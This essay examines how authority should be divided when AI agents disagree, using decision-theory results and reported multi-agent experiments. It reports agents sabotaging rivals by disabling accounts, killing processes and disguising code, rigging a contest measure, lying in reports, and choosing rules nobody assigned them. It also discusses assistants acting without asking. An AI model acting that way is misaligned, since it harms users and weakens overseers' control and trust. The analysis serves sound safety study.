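# Should better-informed AI systems get more authority when AI agents disagree?

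## Disagreement, information and authority among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can take actions or give judgments on its own. Agents working on the same question often reach different answers, and a person or a rule then has to settle whose answer counts for more. An obvious choice is the better-informed agent. Courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses, as do company boards when only one executive knows the plant.

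### Agents, and why systems run several of them

Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools to pursue particular goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four criteria instead of choosing an existing definition: working without constant input from the user, breaking a high-level goal into steps, changing something in the world beyond the conversation, and handling new tasks. The third criterion is too strict for questions of authority, because an agent that only returns a verdict can still decide what happens.

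*Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several language-model instances with separate contexts, coordinated by code. A context is the text a model can read when it answers. A customer-support agent reasons less well about a fault when its context also holds 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history, so a second agent reads the history and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Running agents in parallel also covers more ground in a search, and an agent with a few well-chosen tools picks the right one more often than an agent with forty. However, Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and has seen teams spend months building elaborate systems when better instructions to one agent would have worked as well.

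Developers already build systems in which several AI agents work together. In 2025, notable examples were still few enough for Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* to list them by name, including a system involved in OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such systems are now an ordinary product feature. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a manual page for its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work.

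Separate contexts also cause much disagreement between agents. In the support example, one agent has read the whole order history and the other has read a short summary. If they disagree about what the customer bought, the most likely reason is that one has read more.

### Four agents and a software release

Automated code review is a common use of several agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a version in which separate agents check a proposed change for security holes, test coverage, style and architecture, and a lead agent merges their findings. Most of what follows uses a simpler case, in which four agents judge whether a software change is safe to release. Agent A has read the production logs, which record how the live system has been behaving. Agents B, C and D see only the code. On questions of this kind, A is right 90% of the time, and B, C and D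 are each right 70% of the time. Suppose A judges the change unsafe and the other three judge it safe.

A is *better informed* because it has evidence bearing on the question that the others lack. The 90% and 70% figures are the agents' *competence*, which is how often an agent is right on a given kind of question, whether through evidence or skill. Measuring competence requires *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the agents. *Deference* means that B drops its own verdict and adopts A's.

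The 90% is A's record over many releases. The chance that A is right this time, when three other agents have looked at the change and disagreed, also depends on how good those three are and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Different evidence, different skill, different goals

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) formally describes a multi-agent system in a way that helps to separate the causes of disagreement. Each agent $i$ has a space of possible observations $O_i$, a policy $\pi_i$ that maps what it has seen and heard so far to a choice of action, and a utility function $u_i$ that defines its objective. So two agents can disagree because they have observed different things, because one policy makes better use of the same observations, or because their objectives differ.

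Disagreements that come from different evidence are the easiest of these to resolve, at least on paper, because agents can share evidence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only single agents held favoured the right one. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts came close to 100%, so the groups went wrong because the decisive facts were not shared or not believed, not because the agents lacked the skill to solve the problem. The best remedy for this kind of disagreement is therefore to give all the evidence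 to every agent, or to one agent who decides. Giving A extra authority is second best, for cases where the logs are too long to share or confidential, or where there is no time.

Sharing evidence does not remove differences in skill. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, review the same proposals with the same data. Of 48 proposals that broke a binding constraint, Mistral's reviews brought 47 back within it and Qwen's brought back 27. But on 48 proposals that were already correct, Qwen left all of them alone, while Mistral replaced every one with something worse. Part of this difference is probably a habit of intervening or holding back rather than skill, but the effect on the decisions is the same. It helps to score each agent separately on each kind of question, because a single overall score would have hidden this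 pattern. A designer can then use the scores to weight the agents or to send each question to the right one.

When agents disagree because their goals differ, neither need be wrong. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to migrate one piece of server software, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Each agent was correct about its own instructions, so no log file could have resolved the conflict, and the remedy is to go back to whoever set the goals.

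In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to let a performance contest between the programming languages decide. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents then conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for. When agents use a fact-finding procedure to settle a conflict of goals, the agent that chooses the measure can determine the result.

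In practice, the causes of disagreement overlap. A may disagree with B because it has read the logs, runs on a stronger model, and has instructions that penalise outages while B's penalise delay. To separate these causes, a designer can first give both agents the same evidence and see how much disagreement remains, then score both on past cases with known answers where they still disagree. If A and B agree on the probability of an outage but still disagree about the release, they differ about how much risk is acceptable, which the owner of the software should decide.

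### Forms of authority, from advice upward

Authority is the degree to which an agent's judgment determines what people or other agents believe or do. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international synthesis of AI safety research, lists uncertainty about which agent acted, or on whose authority, among the hazards of multi-agent systems.

The same review can help or harm depending on how much authority the reviewer has. In his main experiment, Ali applied two rules to each review. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under an evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer produced a record, which a program could check, showing that the proposal broke the binding constraint and that the replacement did not. With broad override, each of the two models turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones, while the gate left all 96 unchanged, a protection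 that follows from the rule itself. But on a second set of tasks, where many proposals were permissible but not the best available, the gate blocked improvements that would have raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Frontier models would presumably spoil fewer correct answers than these two small ones, but the trade-off would remain.

*Advice* is the weakest form of authority. Agent A reports what it found in the logs, and somebody else decides. Advice isn't formally binding, but a title can lead other agents to treat it as if it were. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, once one agent carried a cue of authority, downstream agents dropped plans that met the written standards in favour of its view.

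A *heavier vote* counts for more than the other agents' votes. Its *weight* is the number it is multiplied by in the count. If B, C and D each have weight 1 and A has weight 2, the three can still outvote A together, but A wins if any of them sides with it. Above weight 3, A wins every vote. How much weight A should have depends on how accurate each of the four agents is and on how much their errors overlap.

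An agent can also have the power to *settle disputes between others*. An *arbiter* is an agent, a test or a person that settles a disagreement without being a party to it. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, the agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each finding was valid and new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends either an arbiter agent or a fixed rule of priority for each type of task, and warns against leaving the method implicit. A could reasonably arbitrate between B and C when they read the code differently. But here A is one of the parties, so making it the arbiter would in effect decide the dispute in its favor.

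*Acting without consent* is stronger still. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures it by listing 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of credentials, and working out the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each one. A participant that can bring about an outcome alone needs nobody's agreement. In the two approval-based modes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 597 of the outcomes are possible. The agent can bring about 318 of these (53%) alone, and the other 279 need a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. Full Access mode adds only two possible outcomes, but it lets the agent bring about all 599 without a second party.

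Labels can also mislead in the other direction. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Plan mode that restricts file editing, yet Chen and colleagues found that a single agent can reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary mode, because it can still run commands that change files. Authority also spreads when agents create other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. In Codex, an assistant that the main agent starts has as much power as the main agent, so a second agent adds a safeguard only if its agreement is necessary.

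For the software release, this form of authority divides naturally into the right to block a release alone and the right to ship one alone. A might have only the first. A wrong block causes a delay, while a wrong release may cause an outage, so there is no reason to grant both rights together.

The strongest form is *deciding who has authority*, which includes choosing the rule that combines the judgments. A disagrees with the other three, so a simple majority releases the change, while a rule that follows the agent with the best record holds it back. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides the outcome, without changing any agent's opinion.

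Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models choose the rule for combining preferences when nobody has assigned them that choice. The study used the preferences of two users rather than the judgments of agents, but the problem has the same structure. Suppose two people rate one option 10 and 2, and another option 5 and 5. The first option wins if the rule is to maximise the total, and the second wins if the rule is to protect the less satisfied person. Du gave three current models cases in which these two rules conflicted. When the request did not specify who should choose the rule, the models recommended an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When one explicit instruction kept the choice with the users, the models almost always stopped and asked. All three models could apply either rule perfectly when told to, but they favoured different outcomes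 when given no rule, so a team that picks a model may also be picking a rule.

### Ignoring the informed agent and obeying it

The case for giving A more say begins with what it costs to do without A. Suppose the designer leaves A out and takes the majority verdict of B, C and D. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

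A alone is right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 releases, A makes 100 mistakes and the majority of three makes about 216, or more if the three share blind spots. A designer also can't count on open discussion to make the group use A's knowledge. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of language models performed worse than their own expert, even when told which member was the expert.

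However, if B, C and D obeyed A, they would be relying on its account of logs they have not seen. If A misreads the logs or has a reason to shade its report, the others have little to check it against. One of the risks Huang and colleagues tested is that an agent with privileged information in a joint task omits, distorts or invents details to improve its own payoff. The agents further along act on the report, and the cooperation looks successful from outside. A's record of 90% is some protection, but it covers only past questions, and an agent with a goal of its own could be reliable on all questions except the few where that goal is at stake.

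Designers can't solve this problem by telling agents to be more trusting or more suspicious. Anthropic illustrates this with a counterpart to the scattered-facts experiment. A listener agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. The listener needs to be suspicious, whereas groups with scattered facts need to believe a lone dissenter, so an instruction that reduces one failure makes the other worse.

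The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could count on a false report sooner or later contradicting an honest one. B, C and D lack this check because nothing they can see overlaps with the logs. If B could read even a random tenth of the logs, a false report would run some risk of discovery, and A would still keep nearly all of its lead in information.

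## When deferring to a better-informed agent is justified

Suppose first that all the agents have the same goals. A, B, C and D would each hold back an unsafe release rather than ship it, and they agree on how bad an outage is compared with a delay. Whether B should defer to A then depends only on what each of them knows and how well each uses that knowledge.

### Evidence that contains other evidence

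Suppose A has read the code and the logs, while B has read only the code. A could make any decision B would make from the code by ignoring the logs. A's best decision therefore can't be worse than B's, and it is better whenever something in the logs would change it. This is true whatever the decision is and however bad each kind of mistake would be.

The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a general theory, first in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and then, with a more general proof, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). An experiment, in his sense, is any source of evidence. It is defined by how likely each observation is in each possible state of the world. One source is a *garbling* of another if you could produce it by adding noise to the other, without looking at the world again. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial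 Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on a better source $\sigma$ and a worse source $\sigma'$:

- $\sigma'$ is a garbling of $\sigma$.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with $\sigma'$ is also possible with $\sigma$.
- Every decision-maker who updates by the rules of probability and picks the best option on average does at least as well with $\sigma$, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever the costs.

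The imitation argument above proves the easier direction. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a noisy version of the first.

The agents' verdicts fit this pattern, assuming that A's 90% accuracy and B's 70% hold for safe and unsafe changes alike. Reversing A's verdict at random one time in four gives a verdict that is right with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, the same as B's. So a decision-maker who can use only one of the two verdicts should use A's, however expensive an outage is.

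B may still add information after A has reported. B's 70% could come from a noisy copy of what A knows or from something A has never seen, and the accuracy figures would be the same. In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) showed that when one source ranks above another, it is always possible that the better one includes everything in the worse one plus something extra, but that this fails for some larger collections of sources. A designer therefore can't infer from accuracy scores alone what each agent has seen. However, the designer of an AI system can usually check what each agent had in its context, which the manager of a human committee can't do.

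The theorem also assumes that the agent makes the best use of its evidence. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails for a decision-maker that doesn't, because more informative data can push its beliefs into the region where it makes mistakes. This is a realistic worry for language models, as in the earlier case of the support agent and the long order history. Until somebody has checked that A does better with the logs, its having read them is only a weak reason to defer to it. The 90% figure helps show that it does better only if it comes from releases for which A had the logs.

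### When each agent knows something the other lacks

Now suppose A has read only the logs. The release is unsafe only if the change removes support for an old file format and customers still use that format. The first can be checked only in the code and the second only in the logs. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other.

If the logs show that nobody uses the format, A knows the release is safe. Otherwise, as far as A can tell, the release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. So A is right 75% of the time, and by the same reasoning so is B. Approving every release without reading anything would do just as well, since three quarters of them are safe. An agent that has read both the code and the logs is right every time. Accuracy is 25 percentage points lower than that whether B defers to A or A defers to B.

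Blackwell's ranking places A and B equally in this example, although they know completely different things. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) worked out when one source is more valuable than another regardless of what other evidence the decider has. Every observation from the better source must either reveal the state of the world or include the corresponding observation from the other source. A's evidence fails this test, because finding that customers still use the format neither settles whether the release is safe nor reveals what is in the code. In such a case, the agents should pool their evidence before anyone discusses authority.

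Agents can sometimes exchange conclusions instead of evidence, but only if they interpret each other's conclusions properly. Suppose A and B both report a 50% chance that the release is unsafe. A would report 50% only if customers use the format, and B would report 50% only if the change removes it. Both agents could therefore work out from the reports that the release is certainly unsafe, even though averaging the reports gives 50%.

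In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents start from the same probabilities, update rationally, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. For such agents, a disagreement always means that one has evidence the other lacks. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that this doesn't carry over to language models. Two runs of one model on an identical prompt can give different answers purely because of random sampling, and two different models can differ because of their training. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement and concludes that it carries no information about the world.

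The warning is useful, but the conclusion goes too far. A thermometer has no beliefs either, yet its readings are evidence about the temperature. If B has been right on 70% of past releases, its verdict is evidence about this one, however B produced it. Agents in the systems described so far normally have different contexts, so they do have private information in Aumann's sense. Konigsberg's argument does establish that a designer shouldn't treat disagreement as proof of hidden evidence. Running B several times on the same code would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

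### Handing over the decision

When A can't share the logs, B has to decide whether to let A choose. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) specifies exactly when that makes sense.

Under the traditional principle, called Reflection, you should adopt an expert's probabilities as your own when you learn them. This works badly for *modest* experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. When you learn that a modest expert is the expert, you know something it doesn't, so you shouldn't copy its opinions exactly. A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert, but this is too weak. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who assigns only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. If you are undecided between the two and let this expert bet one unit for you at even odds, you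 are sure to lose, whereas picking a side blindly would break even on average. You can know all this and still satisfy the repaired principle.

Their own proposal is that you defer to an expert when you would rather have the expert make any decision for you, using its probabilities, than make it yourself with your current ones. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*. Write $E_\pi(X)$ for your estimate of some quantity $X$, and $E(X)$ for the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. You totally trust the expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

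$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

Under total trust, if B learns only that A expects the release to cause at least $10,000 of damage, B's own estimate must also be at least $10,000. The expert can be modest. For example, someone who starts at 50-50 between two possibilities can totally trust an expert who gives 90% to the first when it is true and 80% to the second when it is true. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that "reasonable" covers a wide class of measures.

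The trust has to cover "every quantity" because trusting an expert about every yes-or-no question doesn't always justify deferring. Dorst and colleagues constructed a case with three possible outcomes in which you trust the expert about all such questions, including conditional ones, and still shouldn't hand over the decision. Your probabilities for the outcomes are 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. You expect to lose 0.26 by taking the bet, but the expert would take it under every opinion they might hold. In the release example, a good record on the question "will there be an outage?" therefore isn't quite enough. If the possible results are a smooth release, a short outage and a data breach, the designer also needs to know how well A weighs outcomes that differ greatly in how much harm they do.

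Total trust is demanding in another way, which the running example brings out. Suppose B has read the code and puts the chance that the change is unsafe at 70%. A has read only the logs, and its errors are independent of B's. If a needless delay and an outage are equally bad, B should let A decide: A is wrong 10% of the time, and B would be wrong 30% of the time. But suppose an outage costs 8 and a needless delay costs 1. When A judges the change safe, A puts the risk at 10% and ships, since $8 \times 0.1$ is less than $1 \times 0.9$. From B's point of view, handing over the decision has an expected cost of

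$$0.7 \times 0.1 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.59,$$

while simply holding the release costs 0.30. So B shouldn't let A decide, even though A is much more accurate. A's decision leaves out what B found in the code, and when one mistake is much worse than the other, that omission is expensive. If A had also read the code and made full use of it, the problem would disappear.

Most experts are only worth trusting on some topics. The essay *local trust*, which builds on Dorst and colleagues' paper, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose confidence in rain is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. If you learn that Alice is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you become only 70% confident, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still let her decide on any bet about rain. For example, if a bet is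 only worth taking when the chance of rain is above 72%, her gains at 100% make up for her mistakes at 75%. But you would do even better by hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to treat an authority's judgment. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski hold that a real authority's judgment replaces your own reasons. Others hold that it is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to people who use AI systems and defends the evidence view.

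The main argument for replacing agent B's judgment with agent A's is A's better track record. If A is more reliable, any compromise between their judgments will make B less accurate than full deference would. This argument has some merit. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 70%, with independent errors. A is right and B wrong in 27% of cases, and the reverse is true in 7%, so B would gain 20 points by always deferring. If B keeps its own judgment in one of every five disagreements, it loses a fifth of that gain, and its accuracy is 86% instead of 90%. Language models show a version of this failure in discussions, where they tend to average views instead of deferring to the expert.

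But a crude compromise isn't the same as weighing the evidence. Take the case from the start of the report, where A judges the change unsafe and B, C and D judge it safe. Assume again that half of all changes are unsafe and that all four make their errors independently. The odds that the change is unsafe are then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^3 \approx 0.71,$$

which is a probability of about 41%. So the three less accurate agents are more likely to be right than A. This is because unanimity is informative: when B, C and D all agree, they are right 93% of the time. On the replacement view, B, C and D would each adopt A's verdict, since A is more reliable than any of them individually, and the system would hold back a change that is probably safe.

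Over many releases, following A except when all three others oppose it gives 91% accuracy, only slightly better than the 90% from following A alone. The gain also depends on B, C and D making errors independently. If they always make the same mistakes, their three verdicts count as one, and the change is 79% likely to be unsafe. If A has also read the code and learned everything from it that the others did, their verdicts add nothing and the probability stays at 90%. The replacement view is therefore right when A's evidence includes the others' evidence and A has used it well. The evidence view is right in that case and in the others, but it requires the designer to know how the agents' evidence and errors overlap.

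Lange gives further reasons against replacement. AI systems are opaque, so users may assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. These systems also lack the signs of trouble that human experts show, such as hesitation or incoherent reasons. And people who always adopt the system's answer may lose the skill to check it. The point about hesitation is less true of current language models, which can express doubt and give reasons, although the reasons may not be the real ones. The point about skill applies mainly to people, since a model doesn't get worse at reading code when its answers are ignored. But a designer who shows A's verdict to B before B has reached its own loses an independent check, which has a similar effect.

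In practice, Lange would have users defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. This is closer to replacement with exceptions than to weighing the evidence. It is easier to implement, because a program can check at least some of these conditions. In the release example, B's reading of the code counts as an independent reason if A hasn't seen the code. The condition about comparable authorities needs adjusting, because B, C and D are not comparable to A individually but are comparable as a group when they agree and their errors are independent.

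### When the informed agent wants something else

So far A has wanted what the others want. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens when the informed party has a somewhat different goal. A simple version of their model gives numbers a designer can use.

Suppose the decider must choose what share of users gets the new release on the first day. The best share, $x$, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A knows $x$ from the logs, but the decider doesn't. The decider's loss is the squared distance between the chosen share and $x$. But A's instructions reward fast adoption, so A wants the share to be $x + b$, where $b$ measures the conflict between them. Both know $b$.

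If the decider ignores A, the best choice is the middle, $1/2$. The average loss is then

$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

If the decider delegates, A chooses $x + b$, and the loss is always $b^2$. Delegating is therefore better than deciding without information about $x$ as long as $b^2 < 1/12$, which means $b < 1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$.

There is also a middle course: ask A for the number, and then decide. The trouble is that if the decider simply believed A, A would add $b$ to every report. The decider would see this coming and discount the reports, A would exaggerate further, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium A reports only which of several intervals $x$ lies in. With two intervals, A says "low" or "high", and the decider responds with the midpoint of the interval. Let $c$ be the boundary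 between them. The midpoints are $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$. At the boundary A must be indifferent between the two messages, so A's preferred share, $c + b$, must lie halfway between the midpoints:

$$c + b = \frac{2c + 1}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \tfrac12 - 2b.$$

At $b = 0.1$ the boundary is 0.3, and A says "high" whenever $x$ is above that. An interval of length $L$ contributes $L^3/12$ to the average loss, so asking gives an average loss of $(0.3^3 + 0.7^3)/12 \approx 0.031$, compared with 0.010 for delegating. At most two intervals are possible at this level of conflict, and once $b$ reaches 0.25 the lower interval vanishes and A can't say anything credible.

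| Conflict $b$ | Delegate to A | Ask A, then decide | Decide without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

For two intervals, the loss from asking is $b^2 + 1/48$, where $b^2$ is the same penalty for bias as under delegation and $1/48$ is the extra loss from vague messages. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a decider should prefer delegating to asking as long as the conflict isn't too large relative to the decider's uncertainty. At $b = 0.4$ the conflict is too large, and the decider should keep the authority even though it means deciding without the agent's information.

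B, C and D should tolerate less bias in A when they are less uncertain themselves. If they can already narrow the right share down to a range half as wide, the threshold for $b$ falls by half, to about 0.14.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the informed agent's choice usually makes the decider worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because A then proposes what the decider will approve instead of what it thinks best, so some of its information is lost. The finding concerns a veto held by someone who knows less, so it isn't an argument against letting A, who knows more, block a release.

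Some of the model's assumptions are easy to relax. If A makes errors of its own, with variance $s^2$, the expected loss from delegating is $b^2 + s^2$. If the decider doesn't know $b$, the loss depends on the average of $b^2$, not the average of $b$. Suppose an agent has no bias 90% of the time and a bias of 0.9 the rest of the time. Delegating to it gives an expected loss of 0.081, nearly as much as deciding without its information. Its average bias is only 0.09, and a constant bias of that size would give a loss of 0.008. An agent that is honest except when its own goal is at stake has this kind of uneven bias.

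Other assumptions matter more for AI agents. In the model nobody can verify A's report, whereas a designer can often have another agent read part of the logs. Squared distance is also a poor measure of irreversible harm. The model leaves out agents that choose which evidence to gather and show, competition among several informed agents, and linked decisions. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) found that when two activities are complements, giving the informed agent control of one can make its reports about the other more useful, so sharing control can be worthwhile. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never worthwhile. According to *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, passing the report through an intermediary with the opposite bias can make asking better than delegating for some range of conflicts.

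The 0.29 threshold is safest to use as a reminder that a designer needs a rough estimate of how far A's goal is from the decider's and of how much worse decisions would be without A. If nobody can put a bound on the difference between the goals, A's good record on past questions doesn't justify delegating to it.

### Why an agent with the same goal may still not defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gave some support to the intuition that an AI system with exactly the goals of the person it works for would always let that person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it goes ahead. The person knows what they want, but the robot isn't sure. Since a rational person will stop only harmful actions, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

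The result depends on the person knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type, and the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth the following to both of them:

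| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person learns nothing from being asked. The person refuses on version 1.0 because the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0 because it is worth +2 on average. The average result over all four combinations is $(−1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can keep giving the same answers, and the average becomes $(3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do. The person is better off because the assistant bypasses them half of the time. The assistant has exactly the right goals and no doubts about the person's rationality. It acts alone because it knows something the person doesn't, and because asking selectively makes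 the question informative.

Communication removes the difficulty in this example. If the assistant can tell the person which type of code it has, the person can run the code only when it is compatible. The assistant can then always wait, and the average rises to $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, at least one optimal arrangement has it always defer. By the logic of Blackwell's theorem, the same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows. But if the person instead tells the assistant the version number, the assistant can decide alone, and the average is also 2. The payoffs therefore don't favor either arrangement. A designer who wants the person to stay in control has to design the system so that the assistant reports its information to the person.

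Partly improving the person's information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which adding one possible message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. It isn't clear how often such cases arise in real systems, and the model assumes one round of play, a rational person and feedback that places no burden on the person. If asking took up the person's time, the assistant would have even more reason to act alone.

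The payoff in the model may also leave out things the person cares about, including being able to stop the assistant. A designer who values that for its own sake can require the assistant to wait. In the file example, this requirement lowers the payoff by 0.75 per decision if the assistant can't explain what it knows, and doesn't lower it if the assistant can. This assumes that the explanation is honest, which is safe to assume only while the person and the assistant share the same goals. If the assistant had something to gain from running the code, it could distort its report about the type of code, just as A could distort its report about the logs.

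## How to measure which agent is better informed

In practice, A's 90% and B's 70% would have to come from a test. The designer picks a type of question, runs every agent on past cases with known answers, records what each agent could see, and repeats the test whenever a model or a tool changes. A mistake at any of these steps can make the wrong agent look better informed.

### Building the test

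"Is this change safe to release?" may be too broad a class. Production logs contain a lot of information about load and compatibility but little about security holes, so A could be right 95% of the time about load and compatibility and no more often than B about security. A single figure of 90% would then give A too much authority over security.

The team also won't know the right answer for every release. A release that caused an outage within a week was clearly unsafe, but the team doesn't know whether a blocked release would have caused one. If it blocked the changes that looked worst, its records will mostly lack outcomes for the cases that matter most. It can replay blocked changes on a copy of the live system, although this will miss some failures. The logs A reads in the test must also stop at the moment of the original decision. If they run an hour longer, A can read about the outage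 and score close to 100%.

When failures are rare, a useless agent can have high overall accuracy. If 5% of changes are unsafe, an agent that approves everything is right 95% of the time, which is more often than A. Reporting accuracy separately for safe and unsafe changes is safer.

If agent A has logs that agent B lacks and A scores higher, the designer can run both agents with and without the logs to find out whether A's lead comes from evidence or skill. Calling A a "senior log analyst" in its instructions doesn't measure either one. Suppose A scores 90% with the logs and 72% without them, while B scores 88% and 70%. Nearly all of A's lead then comes from the logs, and B should get them too. If B instead scores only 71% with the logs, A is better at reading them.

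### How many cases are enough

If an agent gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Cases | Interval if the agent scores 90% | Interval if the agent scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
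| 50 | 79% to 96% | 67% to 89% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% | 76% to 83% |

With 50 cases, the intervals overlap widely, and an agent with a true accuracy of 80% would score at least as well as one with 90% in about one test in ten. Around 200 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only cases of the relevant kind count towards these totals, so if 5% of 500 past releases were unsafe, there are only 25 cases for testing how well A catches unsafe releases, too few for a precise estimate.

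Finding the correct answers often takes a lot of work, because an engineer has to investigate each case. The designer can avoid most of that work by giving both agents the same cases and investigating only those on which they disagree. When the agents agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Two agents with 90% and 80% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 26% of yes-or-no questions, so 200 cases need only about 52 investigations. This method measures the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either agent.

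### Why an overall rank is a poor guide

Consulting a published ranking takes much less work than running a test. One prominent ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the current version gives a quarter of its weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60% of the index is based on tests with private questions or unpublished answers, which models are less likely to have memorised. The index is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but a model's average score can rise while it gets worse at the task in hand.

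In November 2026, the new GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher overall than its predecessor but 3 points lower on a separate index for coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The loss came from a 14-point drop on one test, where the model left key facts out of its answers more often. For an agent whose job is to report what is in the logs, that drop matters more than the overall gain.

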